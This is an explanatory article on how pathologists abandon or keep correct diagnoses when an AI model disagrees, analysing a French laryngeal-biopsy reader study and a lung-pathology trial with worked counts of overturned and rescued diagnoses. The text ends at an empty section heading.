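# Pathologists who abandon a correct diagnosis when an AI model disagrees: confidence scores, experience and over-reliance in histopathology

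## What happens when a pathologist and a model disagree about a slide

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue under magnification, and most cancer diagnoses depend on it. A surgeon removes a small piece of tissue, called a biopsy. Laboratory staff fix it in formalin, embed it in wax and cut it into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The sections are nearly transparent, so staff stain them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A pathologist, a doctor who specialises in this work, reads the stained slide and writes the diagnosis that the treating doctors act on.

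Pathologists now do much of this reading on a screen. A scanner photographs the glass slide at high magnification to produce a whole-slide image, which the pathologist can pan and zoom. An AI model can analyze the same image and display a suggested diagnosis beside it. Pathologists are usually more accurate when they use such models, but they sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis because the model shows a different one.

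### Why some slides are hard to read

The pathologist's options depend on the tissue. For the lining of the larynx, the pathologist chooses between four classes: non-dysplastic (including normal), low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia and invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth of the surface lining that has not invaded the tissue below, and high-grade dysplasia is closer to cancer than low-grade dysplasia. Once the abnormal cells invade the deeper tissue, the lesion is an invasive carcinoma.

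Cells change gradually, and the diagnostic classes divide that continuum. In many organs, a pathologist in doubt can order an immunostain, which uses antibodies to mark a particular protein and may settle the question. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a French study of laryngeal biopsies, that no immunostain helps with these lesions. The pathologist has only the shape and arrangement of the cells to go on. When the study's eight pathologists read the slides without a model, their average pairwise agreement was 0.616 on a weighted kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable, but two competent readers still differ on many slides.

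The physical state of the tissue can also make a slide harder to read. If the blade passes through the lining at a slant (a tangential cut), the deepest layer looks thicker than it is, and islands of it can appear to lie in the tissue below. Normal lining can then pass for dysplasia, and real invasion becomes harder to recognise. Forceps can crush a small biopsy and smear its nuclei. A carcinoma can also grow beneath a surface that looks normal, which is unusual and easy to miss. Since the worst lesion on the slide determines its class, one small area may decide the diagnosis.

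### What the model displays

In the French study, the viewer showed three things next to the slide: a predicted class, a confidence score in per cent, and a label marking the score as high or low. The reader could also switch on a heatmap, a coloured overlay in which red tiles had contributed most to the prediction and blue tiles little.

A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely one of the model's predictions is to be correct. It is separate from the pathologist's own confidence, and a wrong prediction can have a high score. The heatmap shows which regions drove the prediction but not which feature of the cells mattered there, so a pathologist who disagrees still has to work out whether the red area contains something she overlooked.

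Other models return a number instead of a class. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in an image that belong to the tumour. The experts did this twice, and the second time they were shown a model's estimate. Seeing such a number can draw a person's own estimate towards it, whether or not it is accurate, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

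### Right and wrong, before and after

In an invented example, a surgeon biopsies a thickened patch on the vocal cord of a 62-year-old man who has been hoarse for three months. The reference diagnosis is invasive carcinoma. A study treats the reference diagnosis as correct, usually because expert pathologists who are not among the readers tested have agreed on it. One pathologist reads the slide without the model's output (the unassisted read) and with it (the assisted read). Both reads and the model's prediction can each be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations.

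| Unassisted read | Model's prediction | Assisted read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma (right) | Carcinoma (right) | Carcinoma (right) | Agreement throughout |
| Carcinoma (right) | Carcinoma (right) | High-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Correct diagnosis lost despite a correct prediction |
| Carcinoma (right) | Low-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Carcinoma (right) | Wrong prediction resisted |
| Carcinoma (right) | Low-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Low-grade dysplasia (wrong) | **Overturned correct diagnosis** (over-reliance) |
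| High-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Carcinoma (right) | Carcinoma (right) | **Rescued diagnosis** |
| High-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Carcinoma (right) | High-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Correct prediction rejected (under-reliance) |
| High-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Low-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Carcinoma (right) | Reader corrects herself against the model |
| High-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Low-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Low-grade dysplasia (wrong) | Over-reliance, with no correct diagnosis to lose |

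Suppose the pathologist recognises the cancer on her own but reports low-grade dysplasia when the model predicts it. This is an overturned correct diagnosis, which the research literature also calls an accepted negative consultation. If on her own she diagnoses high-grade dysplasia, but the model's correct prediction makes her look again and find cells below the lining, this is a rescued diagnosis, or positive consultation. If she keeps to high-grade dysplasia despite the correct prediction, she has under-relied on the model.

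To a pathologist, abandoning a correct diagnosis feels much like correcting a wrong one, because in both cases the model's class differs from hers and she defers to it. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) treats both as forms of the technology's dominance over human judgment, one harmful and one beneficial. Advice simply to trust the model less would therefore prevent some errors but also some corrections.

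Over-reliance covers more than abandoning a correct diagnosis. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which includes cases where a reader was already wrong and switched to the model's different wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only for people whose initial decision was correct. The choice of definition matters for the invented patient, because changing high-grade to low-grade dysplasia makes a wrong report worse even though the pathologist had no correct diagnosis to abandon.

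Both definitions need a disagreement to work on. If the reader and the model each say carcinoma, nobody can tell from the final report whether she followed the model or her own eyes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr[a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ]

Here yᴴ is the human's recommendation, yᴬᴵ is the model's, and a is the final choice. If a pathologist and a model differ on 20 slides out of 100 and she ends up with the model's answer on 12 of them, her reliance is 60%. The 80 slides on which they agree don't count. You can't tell from this figure whether she chose well, because she could have followed the model on exactly the 12 slides where it was right, or on 12 where it was wrong. In the 2026 review, appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

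With four diagnostic classes, a pathologist can also choose a diagnosis that neither follows nor refuses the model's prediction. If she correctly diagnoses carcinoma and the model predicts low-grade dysplasia, she may settle on high-grade dysplasia. The strict definition does not count this as an overturned correct diagnosis, because she has not adopted the model's prediction, but the patient is still left without a cancer diagnosis.

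### Automation bias

The tendency behind such errors is usually called automation bias, which means accepting an automated suggestion without checking it against the other evidence. The idea came from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays. They described automated cues as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that replaces "vigilant information seeking and processing".

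Researchers call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem that an automated aid did not flag, and an error of commission when a person follows an aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both with 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight simulation. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. When the aid gave no alert for six events, these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. On another six events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives.

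In that experiment, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68 without it), even though the aid also introduced new errors. They thought its directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in its accuracy is a poor explanation for why they followed it. These rates come from students in a laboratory simulation and should not be applied to pathologists.

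In medicine, research on this subject began with clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested how clinicians used two diagnostic programs, at a time when most studies measured only the software's accuracy. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reports that the programs led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop it in favour of wrong advice in 6%. In a later study of drug prescribing, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%, partly because participants overlooked dangerous prescriptions that had triggered no alert.

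An error of omission might be missing a small focus of cancer because the heatmap left it blue, while entering "low-grade dysplasia" because the screen displays it would be an error of commission. The two are hard to separate when a model assigns a class to every slide. If it labels a carcinoma as non-dysplastic, a pathologist who agrees has both followed wrong advice and failed to act because no warning came. Goddard's glossary counts following false negative advice as omission, though many readers would call it commission.

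A more serious ambiguity is that automation bias describes how someone reached a decision, while an overturned correct diagnosis is only the result. Rosbach and colleagues measure the bias by counting these results, as Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed in an earlier systematic review, *Automation bias* (2011). This is sensible because it isolates cases in which the pathologist demonstrably could get the answer right. But the count would include both a pathologist who changed her mind after carefully re-examining a borderline lesion and finding the model's class plausible, and a colleague who switched without looking at the slide again.

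### How a reader study works

In routine work, there is usually no record that a pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis. If the model's prediction is on the screen from the start, she never records what she would have said without it. Researchers therefore run reader studies, in which the same people read the same slides with and without the model, and compare both sets of answers with the reference diagnosis.

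The French laryngeal study has a typical crossover design. Eight pathologists each read 115 slides twice, once with AI assistance and once without. The researchers randomised which session each pathologist did first, so that practice and fatigue would not systematically favour either condition. A washout period of at least two weeks separated the sessions to let the pathologists forget their first answers. The researchers also renamed the slides between sessions.

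Rosbach and colleagues kept a two-week gap but had everyone work alone first and with the model second, so any benefit from doing the task a second time would look like a benefit of the model. Goddard left no gap. Her 26 general practitioners wrote a prescription for an invented patient, saw the software's advice, and could then revise. Across 520 answers, they changed a wrong prescription to a right one after seeing the advice in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. The 5.2% is a share of all answers, including the 70% for which the advice was correct.

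When advice follows directly on the first answer, a switch almost certainly has something to do with the advice, but having already committed to an answer may make the pathologist more stubborn than if the advice had been there from the beginning. The crossover design is closer to a workflow in which the prediction is visible throughout. However, a pathologist who reads a borderline slide twice, weeks apart and without a model, will sometimes give two different answers, and in a crossover study some of this variation can look like the model's influence. An answer that matches the model's particular error makes the model's influence more likely but doesn't prove it.

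The setting is also artificial. Readers in the French study had no information about the patient in the unassisted session. In practice, a pathologist normally knows why the surgeon took the biopsy and can ask for further sections or a colleague's opinion. These safeguards might catch some of the errors seen in reader studies.

### Why a lost correct diagnosis matters

If the report on the hoarse man says low-grade dysplasia, his surgeon will probably arrange follow-up instead of cancer treatment. The tumour then grows untreated until his symptoms worsen or someone takes another biopsy. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite evidence that longer delays in diagnosing invasive carcinoma are associated with worse overall survival. They also note that confusing low-grade with high-grade dysplasia can distort decisions about treatment and follow-up, but they consider the distinction between normal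 lining and low-grade dysplasia highly subjective and of little clinical consequence.

Average accuracy hides this difference because it counts every diagnosis equally. A model could help pathologists correct five diagnoses at the border between normal lining and low-grade dysplasia but lead one of them to abandon a correct diagnosis of carcinoma, and their average accuracy would still rise. It is doubtful that patients would be better off overall. The patient with carcinoma would certainly be worse off, because his pathologist would have found the cancer without the model.

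## Laryngeal biopsies: correct cancer diagnoses lost to low-confidence predictions

In the French laryngeal study, a few pathologists recognised an invasive carcinoma on their own but gave a milder diagnosis when they read the same slide with the model's wrong prediction. This happened about five times in 312 assisted reads of carcinoma slides, which is too few to estimate a reliable rate. The study is useful mainly because Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues reported which slides and readers were involved and whether the model's confidence score was high or low each time.

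The researchers trained the model on 1,949 slides from 456 patients at the Hôpital Européen Georges-Pompidou in Paris. The 115 test slides came from 101 patients at the same hospital. Two head-and-neck pathologists who were not on the reading panel classified each test slide independently, then met to discuss the slides they disagreed on. Their consensus was the reference diagnosis.

Eight pathologists from different hospitals then read every slide twice, once with the model's prediction, confidence score (labelled high or low) and heatmap available on screen, and once without them. The score is the difference between the probabilities of the model's two most likely classes, so a score of 40% does not mean the prediction has a 40% chance of being right. All eight readers had a written guide and a video-call tutorial.

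*Evaluating AI-Assistance for Pathologists in Diagnosing and Grading Laryngeal Lesions*, an October 2023 preprint by Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, had already described the same experiment. It includes some details missing from the 2025 paper, such as the threshold between a low and a high score, which was 0.5 (50%). It also describes the panel of eight more clearly: two residents in their last year of training, three head-and-neck specialists and three pathologists who did not routinely read head-and-neck tissue. The 2025 paper lists only seven pathologists, two newly board-certified and five experienced. The residents had presumably qualified in the meantime, and "five" is probably a mistake for "six".

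All eight readers co-authored the study, and two of its lead authors set the reference diagnoses. A company paid for the doctoral research of Lubrano, who did the statistical analysis, though the authors declare no competing interests. Readers with a stake in a study may work more carefully than they would in routine practice, but they may also be better disposed towards the tool, so it is hard to say which way this would bias the results.

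### Fewer missed cancers overall

The model raised the panel's sensitivity for carcinoma, the share of true carcinomas that the readers called carcinoma, from 0.827 to 0.888. Eight readers each assessed 39 carcinomas with and without the model, making 312 reads in each condition, and missed diagnoses fell from about 54 to 35.

On the 76 slides without carcinoma, the readers made about 36 false carcinoma calls unassisted and 32 assisted, out of 608 reads each time, so their improvement did not come from calling cancer more readily.

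The gain varied between classes. The table gives the share of slides in each class that the model and the readers classified correctly. The slide counts are derived from the published percentages.

| Reference diagnosis | Slides | Model alone | Readers unassisted | Readers assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dysplastic | 25 | 0.680 | 0.550 | 0.695 |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 22 | 0.545 | 0.449 | 0.443 |
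| High-grade dysplasia | 29 | 0.414 | 0.608 | 0.612 |
| Invasive carcinoma | 39 | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.888 |

Over all four classes, the model classified 74 of 115 slides correctly, or 64%. The readers were also right 64% of the time without the model, and 69% of the time with it. A model that is no more accurate than its readers can still help them if they make different mistakes from the model and can often tell which answer is right.

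The figures for high-grade dysplasia are good evidence that the readers did not simply copy the model's predictions. The model recognised only 12 of these 29 slides, a sensitivity of 0.414. If the pathologists had deferred to it, their sensitivity would have dropped towards that figure, but it stayed at 0.61. On average, the readers disagreed with the model in 32% of cases.

Some of the claimed benefits are weaker than they look because the researchers used one-sided tests, which can show that assistance made readers better but not that it made them worse. For carcinoma sensitivity, the one-sided p-value was 0.029. The usual two-sided test would double it to 0.058, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. A one-sided test is also an odd choice in a study about the harm that assistance can do.

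The abstract reports that assisted pathologists were more accurate for high-grade dysplasia, but the statistically significant comparison is with the model working alone. The pathologists' own accuracy rose only from 0.788 without assistance to 0.803 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.119).

### The six carcinomas that the model missed

The model misclassified 6 of the 39 carcinomas, each with a low confidence score. Eight pathologists read each slide with the model's help, so there were 48 assisted reads of carcinomas that the model had labelled as something milder. The pathologist still diagnosed carcinoma in 29 of these reads and missed it in the other 19.

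These slides were difficult. Four were cut at a slant, one had crushed tissue, and one showed a carcinoma growing beneath a normal surface. A pathologist working without the model could miss the cancer on any of them, and in about 14 of the 19 misses, the same reader had also missed it in the unassisted session. Those readers may have relied too much on the model, but they did not abandon a correct diagnosis.

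That leaves about five reads in which the pathologist had found the cancer unassisted but missed it with the model. The figure is approximate because Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues mention it only briefly, writing that pathologists had made the correct diagnosis unassisted for four of the six cases and adding "5 slides reviewed" in brackets. This probably means five reads spread over four slides. On the other two slides, both with slanting cuts, everyone who missed the cancer with the model had also missed it without the model.

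The authors describe how four readers went wrong on the six slides:

- Reader 1, who was recently board-certified, followed the model to a diagnosis far from the truth, either low-grade dysplasia or non-dysplastic tissue.
- Reader 5, a community pathologist who did not specialise in head and neck, made the same kind of error.
- Reader 6, a community pathologist who did specialise in head and neck, accepted the model's prediction of high-grade dysplasia.
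- Reader 7, an academic head-and-neck specialist, rejected a prediction of low-grade dysplasia but chose high-grade dysplasia, so this reader missed the cancer as well.

Even five may be too many, because Reader 7 settled on a diagnosis between the model's answer and the correct one. A strict count of overturned correct diagnoses would exclude this case even if Reader 7 had recognised the carcinoma unassisted.

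Nobody read the slides twice without the model, so ordinary inconsistency between reads may also account for some of the five losses. A pathologist who concentrates on the surface of the slide with the hidden carcinoma will call it normal with or without the model. But the readers' answers often matched the model's particular error, so its influence probably explains at least some of the losses.

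Although readers lost about five correct diagnoses on these slides, missed cancers fell by about 19 overall, so readers must have gained at least 24 correct diagnoses elsewhere. The researchers do not report how many of these gains came from the tool leading readers to correct a missed cancer and how many from readers doing better the second time. Even so, a hospital that looked only at the totals would have good reason to be pleased with the tool. The 2023 preprint focused mainly on the totals, with agreement between readers as its main outcome, and presented the experiment as a success, although the lost carcinomas were already in the data.

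The readers had only one slide per biopsy. In a hospital laboratory, pathologists usually have several sections of the same tissue and might have caught some of these errors, because another section may show clearly what a slanting cut has obscured.

Six slides are also too few to show that this model always attaches a low score when it misses a cancer. Even if 39% of its missed carcinomas had high scores in the long run, a sample of six would contain only low scores about 5% of the time. And because no missed carcinoma in the test set had a high score, the study cannot show how readers respond when the model misses a cancer and the screen labels the prediction as high-confidence, which could be the most dangerous situation.

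### Cancers missed despite a correct prediction

Nearly as many of the missed cancers came from pathologists who rejected a correct prediction. In 15 assisted reads, the model correctly predicted carcinoma, 12 times with a high confidence score, but the pathologist diagnosed high-grade dysplasia. Among the carcinoma reads, this under-reliance was about three times as common as abandoning a correct diagnosis.

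The paper reports 35 missed carcinomas in the assisted session, but the 19 misses on slides the model got wrong and the 15 on slides it got right add up to 34. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, but the important numbers in this study are so small that one misplaced read is noticeable.

Readers missed about 6% of the carcinomas that the model had predicted correctly (15 of 264 reads) and 40% of those it had not (19 of 48). The unassisted misses show that the six slides the model did not predict correctly were also harder for people, so the study can't separate the model's influence from the difficulty of the slides.

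Errors from over-reliance were fewer than errors from rejecting a correct prediction, but the worst of them were more severe. In all 15 reads in which a pathologist rejected a correct carcinoma prediction, she chose high-grade dysplasia, the neighbouring class, so the surgeon would still know that the patient had a serious lesion. Some of the readers who followed the model's wrong predictions reported low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia, and a patient with cancer could then be sent home with little more than a follow-up appointment.

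The pathologists could also resist a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. According to the paper, the model labelled three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. The paper also says the model made no other false carcinoma predictions, but this is inconsistent with its own table. A specificity of 0.921 on 76 slides without cancer means six false predictions, as does the reported precision of 0.846 (33 correct out of 39 carcinoma predictions). It is unclear what the pathologists did with the other three.

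Pathologists may resist a false alarm more easily than a false reassurance, possibly because a prediction of carcinoma can be checked. It means that cancer cells have invaded the tissue below, so the pathologist can look for them and has grounds to disagree if she finds none. A prediction of low-grade dysplasia gives her nothing in particular to look for, and if she accepts it, she may stop searching before she reaches the small area that contains cancer. The study did not test this explanation, and three slides would have been too few to settle it.

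### Agreement at high and low confidence

The researchers' main measure was Cohen's kappa with linear weights, which compares two sets of answers and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The weights reflect the order of the classes. If one reader says carcinoma and another says high-grade dysplasia, they are one step apart. Carcinoma and low-grade dysplasia are two steps apart, and carcinoma and non-dysplastic tissue are three. Kappa is then

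κ = 1 − (observed steps ÷ steps expected by chance)

The expected number is what would result if each reader gave each diagnosis as often as before but assigned the diagnoses to slides at random. In an invented example, two pathologists read 100 slides. They agree on 70, differ by one step on 24 and by two steps on 6, which makes 36 steps in all. If chance would produce 120 steps, kappa is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70.

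The study reports kappa between the readers and the reference diagnosis, which measures correctness, and between one reader and another, which measures consistency. With the model's help, the readers' average kappa against the reference diagnosis was 0.73. The model alone scored 0.675, and the authors describe the readers' unassisted average as similar. Agreement between readers improved more, from 0.616 to 0.736.

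Eight readers who see the same prediction will tend to agree with each other more, even when the prediction is wrong. The readers' agreement with each other rose about twice as much as their agreement with the right answer, so some of the new agreement was probably on the model's mistakes.

The results look very different when the slides are divided by confidence score. These kappas appear to measure agreement with the reference diagnosis:

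| | High-confidence predictions | Low-confidence predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.833 | 0.275 |
| Readers unassisted | 0.731 | 0.522 |
| Readers assisted | 0.809 | 0.533 |

On slides with high confidence scores, the model was better than the readers, and they closed about three-quarters of the gap. On slides with low scores, the model was much worse than the readers. Their kappa would have fallen towards 0.275 if they had adopted its predictions there, but it barely changed (p = 0.342). As a group, the readers took useful advice where the model was strong without getting worse where it was weak, which is roughly what a confidence score is meant to achieve.

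Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. In the preprint, they suggested that the pathologists had disregarded the model's predictions when the confidence score was low, but in 2025 they warned that less experienced pathologists had relied on such predictions. Both statements can be true if most readers ignored most low-confidence predictions and a few readers followed a few of them. The average could also have stayed the same because readers switched many diagnoses, with improvements and errors cancelling out. The kappas alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but the lost carcinomas make it unlikely that every reader ignored every low-confidence prediction.

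It is also too early to credit the score itself. A pathologist who never looked at the score might still accept the model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones, because she can see the slide.

Even without assistance, the readers did far worse on the slides to which the model gave low confidence scores (0.522, against 0.731), so the same slides were difficult for both. This fits an earlier test of the score on 128 slides. *Simple and Efficient Confidence Score for Grading Whole Slide Images* (Lubrano, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, 2023) found that low scores fell mostly on the two grades of dysplasia. Scores also tended to be lower on slides where two expert reviewers had initially disagreed.

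This makes a low score difficult to use. It gives the pathologist reason to distrust the model's advice on the slides where she is least sure of her own opinion and would most like advice. The reference diagnosis is also more open to dispute on these slides, so some of the "errors" in the low-confidence group may be reasonable differences of opinion.

### Did less experienced readers ignore the score?

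Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues state in their abstract that the less experienced pathologists did not consider the low confidence scores on the missed carcinomas. They add in the discussion that the more experienced pathologists considered the model's input without following it uncritically. The evidence for this difference is weak, although it is the study's most quotable finding.

The evidence comes from a handful of reads by four people. Readers 1 and 5 followed badly wrong predictions despite the low-confidence label. But Reader 6, a head-and-neck specialist, also followed a wrong low-confidence prediction and missed a carcinoma. The authors point out that Reader 6's error was less serious, but that was because the model's error was less serious. The model predicted high-grade dysplasia, and Reader 6 accepted it. This does not show that Reader 6 would have resisted a prediction of low-grade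 dysplasia.

Reader 7 was the only one of the four who openly departed from the model, and did so in a single read, which was wrong. The contrast between experienced and inexperienced readers therefore rests on two inexperienced readers who followed the model, one specialist who also followed it, and one specialist who followed it only partway.

The authors' description of both Reader 1 and Reader 5 as less experienced is also a problem, because it combines years of practice with knowledge of a particular organ, and those could affect reliance differently. Reader 1 was new to the profession, but the authors identify Reader 5 only as a community pathologist outside the specialty. Reader 5 may have practised for decades. The panel included another newly qualified pathologist, whom the authors do not mention in their account of these errors.

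More fundamentally, the researchers did not measure whether the readers paid attention to the score. They did not track the readers' eyes or report asking them how they had used it. They know only that the screen displayed a low score and that the reader gave the model's answer. A pathologist might never have looked at the score, or she might have noticed it, gone back to a badly cut piece of tissue, and decided that low-grade dysplasia was plausible. The data fit both explanations, although the abstract treats the result as evidence of the first.

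To find out whether the confidence score influenced anyone, the researchers would have needed a third condition in which readers saw the same predictions without the score. A missing comparison also undermines their conclusion that written and spoken instructions are not enough for less experienced pathologists. Every reader received the instructions, and the errors might have been more frequent without them.

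The average results further complicate the warning, because the readers whom Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues consider most vulnerable to the model's errors also benefited most from its advice. In the preprint, the residents reached a kappa of 0.725 with the model and the non-specialists 0.744, compared with 0.718 for the specialists. The specialists had gained little from assistance, while the other two groups had improved enough to match them. With two or three people in each group, the small differences between these figures are not meaningful. The less experienced readers could easily be both more vulnerable and more helped, since someone who changes her mind more often has more chances to be corrected or misled.

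The authors suggest making low-confidence predictions more conspicuous, for example with a pop-up alert. This would help a reader who had overlooked the label, but it would do much less for one who had seen it and still found the model's answer convincing. The study does not show which kind of reader abandoned the five correct carcinoma diagnoses.

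## How often correct diagnoses are overturned, and how to count them

In the French laryngeal study, pathologists lost about five correct carcinoma diagnoses. That is 1.6% of their 312 assisted reads of carcinoma slides, or about 10% of the 48 reads in which the model missed the cancer. The pathologist had found the cancer without AI in at most 34 of those 48 reads (the 29 that ended correctly plus the five lost diagnoses), so the rate among those reads is at least 15%. Any of these figures could appear in an abstract as the rate at which AI misleads pathologists.

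Overturned correct diagnoses can be counted per read, per wrong prediction by the model, or per correct diagnosis that a wrong prediction contradicts. The rate per read matters most to a hospital that wants to know how many patients an installed model would harm. Only the third rate measures how easily a wrong prediction sways a pathologist who can diagnose the slide correctly, because the other two also count reads in which the pathologist had no correct diagnosis to abandon or the model's prediction was right.

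Suppose N is the number of assisted reads, W the number in which the model is wrong, C the number of those in which the reader was right unassisted, and O the number of overturned correct diagnoses. Then

O/N = (W/N) × (C/W) × (O/C)

The rate per read is therefore the product of the share of slides the model gets wrong, the share of those slides that readers get right alone, and the rate per contradicted diagnosis. A study's rate per read can be very low either because its pathologists resist wrong predictions or because its model rarely makes them.

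### The PulmoFoundation lung trial

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate all three rates. The study tested PulmoFoundation, a model for reading lung tissue, with eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou. Each pathologist diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with the model's predicted diagnosis and once without it, with a four-week washout in between. Four pathologists, chosen at random, started with the model and the other four started without it. This produced 5,264 pairs of reads.

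The cases posed four kinds of question:

- whether a tumour in a biopsy had started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere (129 cases)
- whether a frozen section, a slide that staff prepare within minutes during an operation, showed benign or malignant tissue (99 cases, all of which had left the original pathologist in doubt)
- which of the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer was present (270 cases)
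- which of five organs a tumour had come from (160 cases)

When the pathologists saw the model's predicted label without a confidence score, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The table groups the published counts by whether the model was right.

| Unassisted read → assisted read | Model right (5,144 reads) | Model wrong (120 reads) |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 4,327 | 22 |
| Right → wrong | 20 | 12 |
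| Wrong → right | 473 | 4 |
| Wrong → wrong | 324 | 82 |

When the model was wrong, pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 12 reads. They gave the model's answer in all 12, so these are overturned correct diagnoses in the strict sense. These 12 reads make up 0.2% of all reads and 10% of the 120 reads with a wrong prediction. But the pathologists had been right unassisted in only 34 of those 120 reads. They kept the correct diagnosis in 22 and abandoned it in 12, so they abandoned 35% of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted.

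Readers of the paper could therefore correctly conclude either that the problem is negligible or that it affects a third of the cases in which it can arise. The 35% figure is also very imprecise. If the 34 reads were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 52%, but the true uncertainty is greater because the 120 reads come from only 15 cases, each read by the same eight people. Pathologists abandoned four of the six correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted for the two types of lung cancer, and none of the three for the frozen sections.

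These readers may also not have been typical. According to the paper, they did not know the study's hypotheses, but six of the eight are among its authors, and one of those six helped to design the study and analyse the data.

### Wrong together

Guo and colleagues draw more attention to another figure. When the model was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its prediction in 93 of 120 reads (77.5%), which they describe as adopting the erroneous label. In 81 of those 93 reads, the same pathologist was also wrong without the model, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model led pathologists into a mistake.

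Three of the four questions had only two possible answers, so a pathologist who got one of these wrong on her own had already given the same answer as a model that also got it wrong. This accounts for 36 of the 81 reads. Seeing the prediction may have made her surer of her mistake, but it did not cause it. The other 45 reads concerned the organ of origin, where some pathologists may have changed from one wrong answer to another.

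The 77.5% therefore mostly shows that the model and the pathologists tended to get the same cases wrong. On the 15 cases that the model got wrong, the pathologists were right only 28% of the time unassisted, compared with 83% over the whole trial. This overlap is also why the rate per wrong prediction is much lower than the rate per contradicted diagnosis.

### Rescued diagnoses

Guo and colleagues count 477 reads in which a pathologist corrected a wrong diagnosis while using the model. The model showed a wrong prediction in four of these. Excluding them leaves 473 rescued diagnoses, or 39 for every correct diagnosis overturned. This ratio is a strong argument for a hospital to use this model on similar cases.

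To judge the pathologists' decisions, it is fairer to compare corrected errors and overturned correct diagnoses as shares of the reads in which each could have occurred. The model was right and the unassisted pathologist wrong in 797 reads, and in 473 of these (59%) the pathologist gave the right answer with the prediction. When the model was wrong and the unassisted pathologist had been right, the pathologist followed the model 35% of the time. The pathologists were therefore more likely to accept a contradiction when it was correct, but they were far from reliable at telling correct contradictions from incorrect ones. They also stayed wrong in 324 reads despite seeing the right answer, so under-reliance led to many more wrong diagnoses in this trial than over-reliance did.

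### Pathologists also disagree with themselves

In all these counts, a difference between two reads is attributed to the model, although pathologists sometimes change their answers between sessions without one.

In the lung trial, 32 reads were right without the model and wrong with it. In 20 of them, the model displayed the correct diagnosis, so its prediction is unlikely to have caused the error. Nine of the 20 were in the easiest third of cases, which the pathologists got right 99% of the time unassisted, so some were probably slips.

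The word "overturned" can also mislead because half of the pathologists read the cases with the model first. If one of them followed a wrong prediction and then got the case right alone four weeks later, the trial counts an overturned correct diagnosis. The count shows that she was able to get the case right, which is important, but she did not consciously give up a correct diagnosis because she had not yet made one when she saw the prediction.

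Pathologists who had been right unassisted went wrong in 20 of 4,347 reads (0.5%) when the model's prediction was correct, compared with 35% when it was wrong. Using the 0.5% as an estimate of background noise exaggerates the model's influence for two reasons. First, a correct label on the screen steadies a pathologist who might otherwise have wavered, so it suppresses some of that noise. Second, the 15 cases with wrong predictions were much harder than the rest, and when most of a panel gets a case wrong, some of the correct answers will be close calls that the same people would not repeat.

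The direction of the changes is more informative. If the predictions had no effect, right answers should turn wrong about as often as wrong answers turn right, because the order of the two sessions was random. On the cases with wrong predictions, 12 reads went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so the pathologists were right 34 times without the model and 26 times with it. On its own, this is weak evidence of harm, because a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if all 16 changes were independent.

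A better reason to think the model caused some of the 12 losses is that the pathologists clearly followed its predictions on the other cases, where 473 reads changed from wrong to right and only 20 from right to wrong. The label didn't indicate which predictions were wrong, so the wrong ones probably influenced them too.

The four changes in the other direction also put a rough upper limit on the model's share of the losses. If chance alone would have produced at least four losses, the model caused at most about eight of the 12, and the rate of losses it caused per contradicted diagnosis is closer to 24% than 35%. The true figure could be lower, because a wrong prediction presumably also kept some pathologists from correcting themselves. These counts are too small for the exact number to be reliable.

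### Separating influence from noise

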